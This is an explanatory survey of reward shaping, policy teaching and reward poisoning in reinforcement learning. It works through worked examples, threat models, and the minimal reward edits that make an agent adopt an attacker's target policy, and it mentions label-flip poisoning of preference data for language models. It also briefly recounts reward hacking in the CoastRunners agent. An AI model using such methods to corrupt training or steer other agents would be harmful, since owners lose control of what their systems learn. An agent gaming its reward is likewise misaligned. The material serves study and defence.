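# Reward shaping and reward poisoning: how learning agents can be steered through their rewards, and what attacks are assumed to know and cost

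## How a learning agent depends on its rewards, and how to describe someone who changes them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it learns from the rewards alone and over time settles on whatever behaviour brings the most reward. Recommender systems can learn this way from clicks, purchases and the time people spend on a page, and conversational systems from the mood of a user's reply, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) note in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*.

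Whoever can change an agent's rewards can change its behaviour without touching its program. The path by which the reward reaches the learner is called the reward channel, and people interfere with it for good reasons as well as bad. Reward shaping means changing or adding to an agent's rewards to influence how or what it learns. Designers often do this to speed up learning, and one form, potential-based shaping, does not change which behaviour is best. In policy teaching, an interested party changes the rewards, usually by providing incentives, so that the agent adopts behaviour the party prefers. Reward poisoning means changing the rewards without authorisation to corrupt what the agent learns. All three practices largely share the same mathematics. Zhang and colleagues write from the attacker's side, but point out that their framework also serves a teacher who wants the agent to learn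 the right behaviour sooner.

### The parts of the model

Most of the theory describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability.

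The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite and makes the agent favour rewards that arrive soon. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 acts as though the interaction had a one in ten chance of ending at each step.

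The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the sum it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Chi and colleagues recall a standard result that in a process of this kind, at least one policy is best from every state at once. Apart from ties, then, a set of rewards favours a single behaviour.

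At the outset the agent does not know the Q-values. Q-learning is a method for estimating them from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it moves one entry part of the way towards a fresh estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in the next state]

Here r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps trying alternatives. The reward appears only once in the update formula, so if someone adds an amount to r, the updated entry changes by α times that amount. Later updates use the altered entry to estimate the values of the states that lead to it, so the error spreads backwards through the table.

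### A task with two states

A very small task can show most of what can happen. In state X, the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or go to state Y, for a reward of 0. Once in Y, it has no further choices and receives a reward of 0.8 at every step forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

Staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Being in Y is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, but the agent takes one step to get there and earns nothing on that step, so going is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent therefore stays. No policy could earn more than 10 here because, as Chi and colleagues observe, rewards of at most 1 per step have a discounted sum of at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The agent would stay for any discount factor below 1, since going is always worth 0.8γ times as much as staying.

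A Q-learner learns this gradually. If its table starts at zero and α is 0.5, the entry for staying rises to 0.5 the first time the agent stays and to 0.975 the second time. It approaches 10 with enough practice and a learning rate that shrinks suitably. The entry for going remains at zero until the agent has spent some time in Y and learned that Y gives rewards. It then rises towards 7.2, provided that the task restarts in X often enough. Anyone who wants the agent to end up in Y has to overcome the final gap of 2.8.

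Regret measures how much an agent loses while it is still learning. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is the sum, over separate runs (episodes), of the difference between the best value attainable from the starting state and the value of the policy the agent used. Suppose each run of the two-state task begins in X and ends with probability 0.1 after every step, so that the discount factor is the probability of continuing. Each run in which the agent leaves at once adds 2.8 to the regret. An agent that does so in 100 runs out of 10,000, and stays in all the others, has a regret of 280, or 0.028 per run. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per run tends to zero as training continues.

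Such a guarantee applies to the rewards the agent receives. If someone replaces them according to a fixed rule, a no-regret learner will become very good at collecting the replacements. A better learning algorithm therefore does not by itself protect the agent, and may even make it more reliable for the attacker.

### Poisoning, evasion and reward hacking

An agent receives observations and rewards from its environment and sends back actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) treats each of these three signals as a separate point of attack. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most published attacks on agents built from neural networks target the observations and the environment, and relatively few target the rewards.

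Many attacks on observations don't affect the agent's learning. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the attacker slightly disturbs what a trained agent observes at each step, so that it misjudges where it is and acts wrongly. Security researchers call this evasion. Zhang and colleagues stress that such an attack can do severe damage without modifying the policy; when the false observations stop, the old behaviour returns. Poisoning happens during learning, and its effects last longer. An agent that has learned from false rewards that going is better than staying will keep leaving X after the attack ends, unless further training on unaltered rewards corrects it.

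Poisoning can also happen after deployment. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) deals with agents whose networks no longer change but which adjust their behaviour to a running record of recent states, actions and rewards. An attacker who falsifies some of those rewards is still poisoning the agent, because the rewards can still alter its behaviour.

In reward hacking, an agent scores well without doing the intended task because the designer wrote a reward that fails to capture what was wanted. No attacker is involved. In 2016, an OpenAI agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle through three targets for points instead of finishing the race. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), excludes such design flaws from its classification of attacks on machine learning.

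Still, the agent's behaviour alone may not reveal whether the designer made a mistake or an intruder changed the rewards. Suppose that the designer of the two-state task wanted the agent in Y and meant Y to give a reward of 1.8 per step. Going to Y would then be worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, and the agent would go. If the designer types 0.8 by mistake, the agent stays. If the designer types 1.8 and an intruder lowers each of Y's rewards to 0.8 before it reaches the agent, the agent stays for the same reason. The two cases differ in who set the number and with what authority, and a defender has to look for that difference in the reward channel.

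### Five questions about an attack

Two studies can both report that reward poisoning succeeds and mean very different things by it. They can differ in what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, when the attacker acts, what the attacker wants, and what the study counts as cost. NIST covers the first four by sorting attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Cost must be considered too, because without it the problem is trivial. An attacker who could rewrite the whole reward table at no cost could set the reward to 1 for every desired action and 0 for every other, which would make the desired policy the best one in any finite task.

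Studies differ in how much they assume an attacker can change. Huang and colleagues describe two from 2019. In Huang and Zhu's study, the attacker can reach the reward signal only in certain states, while in Ma and colleagues' study, the attacker can rewrite any reward in a stored dataset. Huang and Zhu found that falsifying the reward in even one state can alter the learned action in many others, because the effect spreads backward through the Q-table. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter each reward as it passes to the agent, up to a fixed limit. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists separately the work in which attackers tamper with the agent's actions before they take effect, or with how the environment responds.

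Labels for what an attacker knows need the most care, because their meaning varies considerably between studies. A white-box attacker knows the environment and, in some studies, the learner's internal state too. A black-box attacker must work from observation. The white-box attacker in Zhang and colleagues reads the learner's Q-table at every step and lacks only knowledge of future chance events. The white-box attacker in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) knows the environment but uses a strategy meant to work against any no-regret learner, so the contents of the learner's memory matter much less. In general security usage, NIST describes a black-box attacker as having minimal or no knowledge of the system, though the attacker may be able to send it queries. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses an intermediate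 gray-box class for an attacker who sees states and rewards but does not know the learning algorithm, although work on reward poisoning would often call that attacker black-box.

The two assumptions support different conclusions. NIST defends studying white-box attackers as a worst-case test. The argument works well for negative results, because if an attacker who knows everything cannot succeed within a given budget, one who knows less cannot either. A successful white-box attack is weaker evidence about real attackers, who may never have the knowledge it relies on. Black-box attackers usually try to make up for what they don't know by building a model of the environment or the agent from what they can observe, then planning against that model. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do this, and say that their formal results cover the white-box setting while the support for the black-box version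 is mainly experimental.

The timing of an attack matters partly because it determines what the attacker can see. Someone who edits a stored dataset before training can see all of it at once, and Zhang and colleagues consider this the easier problem. Someone who intervenes during training must decide on each change as the reward arrives, without knowing what the agent will do next, but can respond to the learner. An adaptive attack bases its changes on what the learner has learned so far, whereas a non-adaptive one applies the same change whenever the same state and action occur. Both kinds require interfering with training, which *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues is not always feasible. It would be feasible with an untrusted simulator, an example that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues offer.

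Some attackers want the learner to adopt a particular behaviour, called a target policy. Others only want it to perform poorly, in any way. In the two-state task these aims coincide, because leaving X at once is the worst thing the agent can do. In larger tasks they can differ, because a target policy may suit the attacker very well while barely reducing the agent's performance, as when a recommender learns to favour one seller among several equally good ones. Zhang and colleagues also allow partial targets, which specify the agent's behaviour in only a few states. A less demanding goal should be easier to achieve, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success.

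A study may measure an attack's cost as the size of a one-off edit, the number of steps until the agent complies when each change is capped, or the total of all changes made during training. An attack with a low cost by one measure can have a very high cost by another.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof can establish that no attacker of a certain kind will succeed, which no number of failed attacks could show. But it holds only for environments that meet its assumptions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove their results for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. They caution that the guarantees may not carry over to a more complicated environment that is only approximated this way.

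Researchers use simulations to test whether an attack still works when the assumptions don't hold, for instance when the learner uses a neural network instead of a table. A success shows that the attack is possible against that learner in that task, but a failure is less conclusive because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

Experiments on language models use rewards that come from people. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model towards the answers the annotators preferred. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) concerns an attacker who reverses some of those comparisons. Such work can show how much false feedback a realistic training process tolerates. Because the attacker flips choices instead of adding an amount to a numerical reward, the amounts of tampering reported in the two settings are not directly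 comparable.

Only observation of deployed systems can show that anyone carries out such attacks, and there is little evidence of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release in 2016. The case shows that people will try to corrupt a system that learns from them. It is weaker evidence of reward poisoning in the strict sense, because Zhang and colleagues describe users teaching the chatbot what to say and don't mention anyone altering a reward signal.

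## Theory of reward shaping and of paying an agent to change its policy

By the mid-1990s, designers were adding rewards to help agents learn, long before researchers began to study reward poisoning. An agent that is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before its first success, so the designer also rewards it for progress. Sometimes the agent then learns to collect the progress rewards and never reaches the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it an extra reward that seemed reasonable, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward repeatedly.

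### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards carry no such risk. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

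The bonus for each transition is γΦ of the state the agent enters minus Φ of the state it leaves, where Φ is the potential and γ is the agent's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus preserves the optimal policy, whatever potentials the designer picks.

A short proof, which Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, set out, consists of adding up the bonuses. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second comes one step later, so discounting turns it into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and if the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Whatever the agent does from s₀ onwards, then, its total changes by −Φ(s₀). For the Q-values this means

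new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potential depends on the state but not on the action, so shaping does not change which action has the highest Q-value in a state. But if a run ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the sum, and it depends on where the agent finished. Giving every final state a potential of zero removes this term.

In the two-state task, staying in X is worth 10 and going to Y is worth 7.2. Suppose a designer gives X a potential of 0 and Y a potential of 5. Staying in X earns no bonus. Going to Y earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, but each later step in Y brings a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. This lowers the reward per step in Y from 0.8 to 0.3, and the value of being there from 8 to 3. Going to Y is therefore still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.2.

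The bonus does affect the agent's behavior during learning. If the Q-table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, the first trip to Y raises the entry for going to 2.25, while the first stay raises the entry for staying only to 0.5. For a while the learner prefers to go, and it has to keep trying the alternative to find out that staying is better. These potentials mislead the learner, but potentials equal to the true values of the two states, 10 for X and 8 for Y, would help it. The reward for staying would then be 0 and the reward for going −2.8, so one trial of each action would be enough to show which is better.

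A result of Wiewiora's, which Devlin and Kudenko recount, explains this behaviour. With fixed potentials, a shaped learner acts just like an unshaped one whose Q-table starts at the potentials instead of at zero, as long as it chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values. The potentials therefore serve as initial estimates of value, which the learner corrects with experience.

### In what sense the condition is necessary

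Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy are adding a potential-based bonus, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, and adding the same constant to each. Other bonuses may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in some tasks.

Suppose the designer of the two-state task pays a bonus of 1 for going and nothing otherwise. No potentials could produce this bonus. Staying in X earns no bonus only if X's potential is 0, and staying in Y earns none only if Y's potential is 0, but if both are 0, going earns none either. The bonus still does no harm in this task, because it raises the value of going only to 8.2, and staying is worth 10. If Y paid 1.1 per step, going would be worth 9.9 without the bonus and 10.9 with it, so the bonus would change the agent's choice. Whether the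 bonus is safe therefore depends on the task's rewards, and a designer who doesn't know them can't tell. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in each particular task.

### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed, but some designers let a program adjust them as the agent learns. Researchers had suggested that the agent could not settle on a policy until its potentials had settled. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it can. The bonus only has to use the potential that each state had when the agent arrived there:

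F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The terms cancel as before, because what the agent gave back on leaving a state is still what it gained on entering. Devlin and Kudenko also demonstrated the result with random potentials that never stopped changing.

The shaping rule must use each state's potential at the right time. Suppose Y has a potential of 5 whenever the agent arrives and drops to 0 straight afterwards. Under the correct rule, the agent gains 4.5 on going to Y, loses 5 on its next step and receives no bonus after that, so going is still worth 7.2. If a programmer mistakenly subtracts Y's current potential, the agent keeps the 4.5 without the later loss. Going is then worth 4.5 + 7.2 = 11.7, and the agent leaves X.

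The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn in one environment. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. But there may be several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the agents reach by changing what they try early on. Someone could conceivably steer the outcome this way without changing what is optimal for any agent.

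The theorem shows that a very large change to the rewards can have no lasting effect on a single agent that learns for long enough. Potentials of 0 and 5,000 would add 4,500 to the reward for going and subtract 500 on every step in Y, but the agent would still end up staying. Raising Y's reward by only 0.32 per step, to 1.12, would make going worth 10.08 and change the optimal policy. Steering an agent therefore requires a change that no potential could produce and that is large enough to close the gap in value between the policies.

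### Paying for a particular policy

In policy teaching the change is a payment. A teacher who wants a pupil to study can offer prizes but can't do the studying, and a retailer who wants reviews can offer discounts but can't write them. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, modelled situations like these with an interested party who attaches a payment Δ(s) to each state. The agent has rewards R of its own and plans as though its rewards were R + Δ. In the simplest version the interested party knows R and has a target policy in mind, and the problem is to

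minimise the expected discounted payments, from the starting state, to an agent that follows the target policy

subject to three conditions:

- under R + Δ, the target action in every state beats every other action by at least a small margin ε;
- the expected discounted payments do not exceed a budget, Dmax;
- no payment is negative.

Once the target policy is known, its value is a linear function of the rewards, so all of these conditions are linear. The problem is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large.

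In the two-state task, an interested party who wants the agent in Y can pay it an amount d for each step there. Going to Y is then worth 9 × (0.8 + d), which exceeds 10 if d is more than about 0.31. The discounted cost of these payments is 9d, so the party must spend just over 2.8. If payments could depend on actions, the party could instead pay a single sum for leaving X, but that sum would also have to exceed 2.8. Either way, the payments must at least make up for what the agent gives up by leaving, so a budget of 2.5 would not be enough.

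The ban on negative payments makes the problem interesting. Without it, the party could threaten to cut the reward for staying from 1 to 0.71. Staying would then be worth 7.1, so the agent would leave. The party would never have to carry out the threat, so the threat would cost nothing by this measure.

Payments attached only to states cannot strictly induce every policy. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states, in each of which the agent can stay or move to the other. No state payments can make it strictly prefer staying in both, since it would have to find each state better than the other. Payments that depend on the action as well as the state can strictly induce any policy.

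### Choosing what to pay for

An interested party may care more about results than about any particular behaviour. In a companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) model a party that receives its own rewards as the agent moves from state to state. The party must now choose the policy as well as the payments that induce it, to maximise its own reward within the budget.

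This freedom makes the problem NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time that grows polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Zhang and Parkes built a task in which the agent decides, for each item, whether to carry it, though it would rather not. The item's weight is the payment the agent needs to carry it, and the weight limit is the budget. A method that always found the best payments would therefore also solve every knapsack problem.

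Small tasks were still solvable, although the problem is hard in the worst case. On a desktop computer of the time, tasks with 16 states took about 20 seconds and those with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The solving time appeared to grow exponentially.

### Learning what the agent wants from how it behaves

The interested party usually does not know the agent's rewards. Asking may not help, because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences and don't have to answer. Watching the agent also reveals too little. If the agent in the two-state task stays, an observer learns that staying is worth at least as much to it as going, but not how large the difference is, and the payment needed depends on that difference. Zhang and Parkes compare this problem to offering someone five dollars off the price of a car.

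Their solution is for the party to make offers and observe the response. The party guesses a set of rewards that fits the agent's behaviour so far and offers payments that would work if the guess were right. If the agent does not respond as predicted, the guess was wrong, and the agent's new behaviour rules out other possibilities too. The party then guesses again. In the two-state task, suppose payments worth 2 leave the agent in X and payments worth 4 bring it to Y. The gap must lie between 2 and 4, and an offer worth 3 would halve that range. A party that only wants the agent in Y and can afford 4 does not need to narrow the range further.

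Zhang and Parkes proved that the process ends after a finite number of rounds. For the value-based problem, this guarantee is weak on its own, because each wrong guess is certain to eliminate only a small cube of nearby possible rewards. With their experimental settings, the cube has sides of about 0.004, so covering all the possible rewards of even a small task could take an enormous number of rounds.

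The process was much faster in simulations, where a child prefers to stop at the park on the way home from school and the parents offer limited incentives to bring the child home. With the best of four rules for choosing guesses, the parents needed fewer than 7 rounds at every task size, averaged over 10 instances. The tasks were small, and the child always planned perfectly. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) returns to the problem with a given target policy and presents an efficient algorithm that needs only a logarithmic number of rounds, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The paper also covers targets that include only some of the states, and parties who see only part of the agent's behaviour.

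All this depends on the agent responding honestly to each offer. The basic model assumes that the agent's rewards don't change and that it doesn't think ahead to later offers. An agent that did might refuse a fair payment to get a better one later. Zhang and Parkes claim that a simple teaching rule still works if such an agent is patient enough and the budget is large enough to teach the policy. The 2009 paper offers a game-theoretic treatment.

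### Who bears the cost

The interested parties described so far stay within a budget, but *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) considers one who wants to spend as little as possible over a long relationship. In the paper's example, a landlord pays for a tenant's heating and may offer the tenant money each month to choose a lower temperature. If the tenant accepts, the landlord pays the incentive and the smaller heating bill; otherwise the landlord pays the full bill. The landlord bears every cost in the model, including the cost of finding out what the tenant will accept.

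Suppose the usual temperature costs the landlord 10 a month and a lower one costs 4, and the tenant is equally likely to need an incentive of 1 or 3. Offering 3 always works and costs 7 a month. Offering 1 costs 5 if the tenant accepts and 10 if not, an average of 7.5, so offering 3 is better for a single month. Over two months, the landlord does better by offering 1 first and raising the offer to 3 if the tenant refuses. This costs 10 if the tenant accepts the first offer and 17 if not, an average of 13.5, compared with 14 for offering 3 both times. Reddi and Brunskill show that when there is only one alternative action, the landlord needs to track only the lowest and highest incentives the tenant might still require. With K possible incentives, the number of situations to consider is at most proportional to K², so a computer can find the best sequence of offers quickly.

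Learning agents respond to incentives more slowly than the tenant, who has fixed preferences and knows them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies a group of agents that can each reward the others. In one of its games, Escape Room, an agent that goes through a door receives 10, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, at a loss of 1. If each agent learns only from its own rewards, no agent pulls the lever or earns anything. If an agent gave its partner 2 for pulling the lever, the partner would gain a net 1 and the agent could collect 10.

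Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this, because the partner changes its behaviour only after many updates, often several episodes after the gift. Yang and colleagues trained a separate function in each agent to set the rewards it gives to others. The recipients update their policies, and the giver then adjusts its function according to how much its own environment reward changed. Their agents consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room. In its basic form, the method requires a perfect model of how the recipients learn, which makes the giver comparable to a white-box attacker, but it can also work with a model estimated from observation.

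In that method, giving rewards away counts against the giver in a looser sense than it does for the landlord. During training, the incentive function incurs a penalty proportional to the discounted sum of everything it gives away. The penalty does not affect the giver's ordinary policy, and the experimenter chooses its weight.

### Ruling out actions

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, brought policy teaching and reward poisoning together. Their designer lists certain actions as forbidden in certain states, for instance because they are unsafe, and changes the rewards so that the agent avoids them. The agent receives the new rewards before it starts and adopts some policy that is optimal, or nearly so, under them. The designer wants to

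minimise (distance between the original and new rewards) − λ × (performance under the original rewards)

subject to the condition that every nearly optimal policy under the new rewards avoids the forbidden actions in all the states it visits. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and λ sets how much performance matters. Because the agent might adopt any of the nearly optimal policies, the designer has to plan for whichever gives the worst result. This cost is an edit size, and no money changes hands. Banihashem and colleagues note that a cost of this general kind could stand for the incentives a principal pays or for an attacker's need to stay unnoticed.

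The problem is easy when the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose a state offers a forbidden action with a reward of 1 and two permitted ones with rewards of 0.6 and 0.2, and that a permitted action's reward must exceed the forbidden one's by 0.1. Lowering the forbidden reward to 0.5 would be enough, at a distance of 0.5 from the original rewards. The solution that Banihashem and colleagues derive instead lowers the forbidden reward to 0.75, raises the better permitted one to 0.85 and leaves the third unchanged, which reduces the distance to about 0.35.

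When actions do affect later states, the problem becomes NP-hard, even if the designer doesn't care about performance and only wants the smallest change to the rewards. An attacker with a single target policy has a much easier computation, because it only has to enforce that policy. The designer must find which of the permitted policies requires the smallest change, and in a task with 20 states, five actions and one forbidden action in each state, there are 4²⁰ of them, or about a trillion. Banihashem and colleagues proved that even guaranteeing a change within a certain factor of the minimum is NP-hard, and this factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

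They therefore solved a different problem: pick a permitted policy and make it the only nearly optimal one. They searched for good solutions step by step. This problem is still NP-hard, but its solutions are rewards that satisfy the original condition, and they bounded the extra cost. The bound becomes loose if some policy rarely visits a state.

Zhang and Parkes found a similar divide, where the problem is a linear program if the target policy is given but NP-hard if the party can choose the policy. Both hardness results concern the worst case and do not show that typical tasks are hard. Still, they suggest that an attacker who wants to impose one specific behaviour has an easier calculation than a designer who would accept any safe behaviour.

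### What poisoning changes

An attacker can use much of this theory unchanged, because an agent that plans with R + Δ acts the same way whatever the reason for Δ. The main differences are in what the person changing the rewards is allowed to do and has to pay for. A designer or interested party acts openly, so the agent, or whoever runs it, can know about the incentive and has no reason to remove it. A poisoner acts without authorisation, and a defender who notices the change will try to undo it, so the size of a change can matter even when it costs nothing to make.

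Policy teaching also assumes that the agent receives the payments it is promised. When the interested party pays 0.32 for each step in Y, the agent earns 10.08, slightly more than the 10 it would have earned by staying. In Zhang and Parkes's model, an agent can never lose from being offered payments, because it can always keep its old policy and no payment is negative. If an attacker instead adds the same 0.32 to the reward signal, the agent's Q-table will also contain 10.08, but the environment still provides only 7.2, so the agent's owner loses 2.8 and the attacker pays nothing.

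Paying an agent and poisoning its rewards are closer in what they assume about knowledge, timing and aims. Policy teaching usually assumes that the environment is known and the agent's rewards are hidden, whereas a white-box poisoner knows both. In Zhang and Parkes's work, the interested party sets payments before the agent plans, much as an attacker might edit a dataset before training, and revises them only between rounds. In Yang and colleagues' work, agents adjust the rewards they give others while the recipients learn, as an adaptive attacker would. The aims range from inducing a single target policy to maximizing the payer's own return, and an attacker might have either aim.

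The measure of cost changes most. When the attacker does not pay the agent and can use penalties, expected payments are no longer a useful measure, so researchers need another one. Their choice can reverse which attack has the lower cost. In the two-state task, cutting the reward for staying by 0.29 costs nothing in payments, while a bonus for going costs more than 2.8. Measured by edit size, the cut costs 0.29.

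## Theory of poisoning a dataset or a fully known environment

The first studies of reward poisoning measured an attack mainly by its edit size. The attacker has a complete table of rewards, or a complete dataset of them, and changes it once, before the agent learns anything. The attacker chooses new rewards to

minimise the distance between the original and new rewards

subject to the condition that, under the new rewards, the target action in every state beats every other action by at least a margin ε.

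Zhang and Parkes's policy-teaching problem has a very similar condition. Here, the attacker can also lower rewards, and each change counts once, however often the agent collects the altered reward. The margin ensures that a smallest edit exists. If the target action only had to be strictly better, the attacker could always shrink a working edit slightly further.

### The smallest edit in the two-state task

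In state X, staying is worth 10 and going to Y is worth 7.2, so an attacker who wants the agent to go must close a gap of 2.8. Ignoring the margin, the attacker can do this by cutting the reward for staying by 0.28, raising the reward in Y by about 0.31, or raising the reward for going by 2.8.

The three amounts differ because the agent collects each reward a different number of times. An agent that stays receives the reward for staying at every step, so cutting that reward by 1 lowers the value of staying by 10. An agent that goes receives Y's reward at every step from the second onwards, so raising that reward by 1 adds 9 to the value of going. It receives the reward for going only once, so raising that reward by 1 adds 1. Dividing 2.8 by 10, 9 and 1 gives the three amounts.

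The attacker can also change several rewards at once, and the smallest edit that works depends on how the study measures distance. If distance is the sum of all the changes, the smallest edit changes only the most effective reward, cutting the reward for staying by 0.28. If it is the largest single change, the smallest edit changes all three rewards by 0.14, since 0.14 × (10 + 9 + 1) = 2.8. If it is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the smallest edit cuts the reward for staying by 0.154, raises Y's by 0.138 and raises the reward for going by 0.015, for an edit size of about 0.21. All three edits make going as good as staying, so an edit size means little unless the study also states its measure of distance.

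### Editing a stored dataset

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), Ma, Zhang and colleagues applied this formulation to an agent that learns from stored records. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. The attacker can read the whole dataset and rewrite any reward, but leaves the states and actions unchanged. The attacker also knows how the learner will turn the records into a policy, but doesn't need to know the true environment, because the learner works only from the records.

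One of their two victims is a tabular learner. It averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from how often each next state occurs, and plans as though these estimates were exact. For this learner, the attacker's problem is convex with linear constraints, so a computer can reliably find the smallest edit. A solution exists for every target policy because each table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards. The attacker can choose Q-values that favour the target and compute the rewards that produce them.

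The learner averages the rewards recorded for each action, so the total change an attacker must make depends on the number of records. Suppose a dataset from the two-state task contains 100 records of staying, 10 of being in Y and one of going. Lowering the average reward for staying by 0.28 requires a total change of 28 across the 100 records. Raising Y's average enough requires a total of about 3.1, and raising the reward for going requires 2.8, all in one record. Going required the largest change in the table, but it requires the smallest total change in this dataset. An attacker who wants to minimize the sum of all changes therefore does best to look for actions that matter and that the dataset seldom records.

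Ma and colleagues also bounded the size of the smallest edit:

½(1 − γ) × Δ × n^(1/p) ≤ edit size ≤ ½(1 + γ) × Δ × T^(1/p)

Here Δ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's Q-value falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. T is the number of records, and n is the number of records for the state-action pair that has the fewest. The exponent p sets the measure of distance. It is 1 for the sum of the changes, 2 for the Euclidean distance, and infinity for the largest single change, in which case the bounds don't depend on n or T. In the two-state task Δ is 2.8, so the largest change must lie between 0.14 and 2.66. The true minimum is 0.14, which equals the lower bound. Attackers and defenders can both compute this range from the clean data before any attack.

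In Ma and colleagues' simplest experiment, the task has two states, and the agent receives 1 for staying where it is and 0 for moving to the other state. The attacker wants it always to move, with a margin of 1. The smallest edit by Euclidean distance swaps the two rewards. They compared this with potential-based shaping, using each state's true value as its potential. Shaping lowers the reward for staying to 0 and the reward for moving to −1, so the agent still stays. Both edits change all four rewards by 1 and so have an edit size of 2, but the attack reverses the agent's behaviour, while shaping only speeds up its planning.

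Another experiment uses a grid in which the agent walks to a goal. Most steps give a reward of −1, entering certain cells gives −10, and the best route avoids those cells. The attacker wants the agent to take a shorter route that passes through two of them. Measured by Euclidean distance, an edit of 2.64 was enough, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. When the attacker minimised the sum of the changes instead, the edit altered only one reward, raising it from 0 to 3.27 for one action at the goal. The agent could now collect this reward at every step after arriving, so arriving early was worth the two penalties. Raising Y's reward in the two-state task works the same way.

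In a third task, the attacker diverted the agent from a nearby goal to a more distant one by changing 12 of 124 rewards by a total of 1.05. Ma and colleagues suggest that such sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

They describe their edits as small relative to the original rewards, but this comparison can mislead. Adding 100 to every reward in these tasks would make the same edit look far smaller without changing the agent's behaviour or the edit needed to redirect it. It is better to compare the edit with the gap in value that the attacker has to close.

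### Poisoning a controller

The other victim is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller in engineering. Its state is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and velocity, and its action is another list, such as the force to apply. The next state is a linear function of both, plus some noise. The controller tries to keep down a loss that grows with the square of the distance from the goal and the square of the force. For such a problem, the best action is always a linear function of the state:

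action = K × state + k

where K is a table of numbers and k is a constant push.

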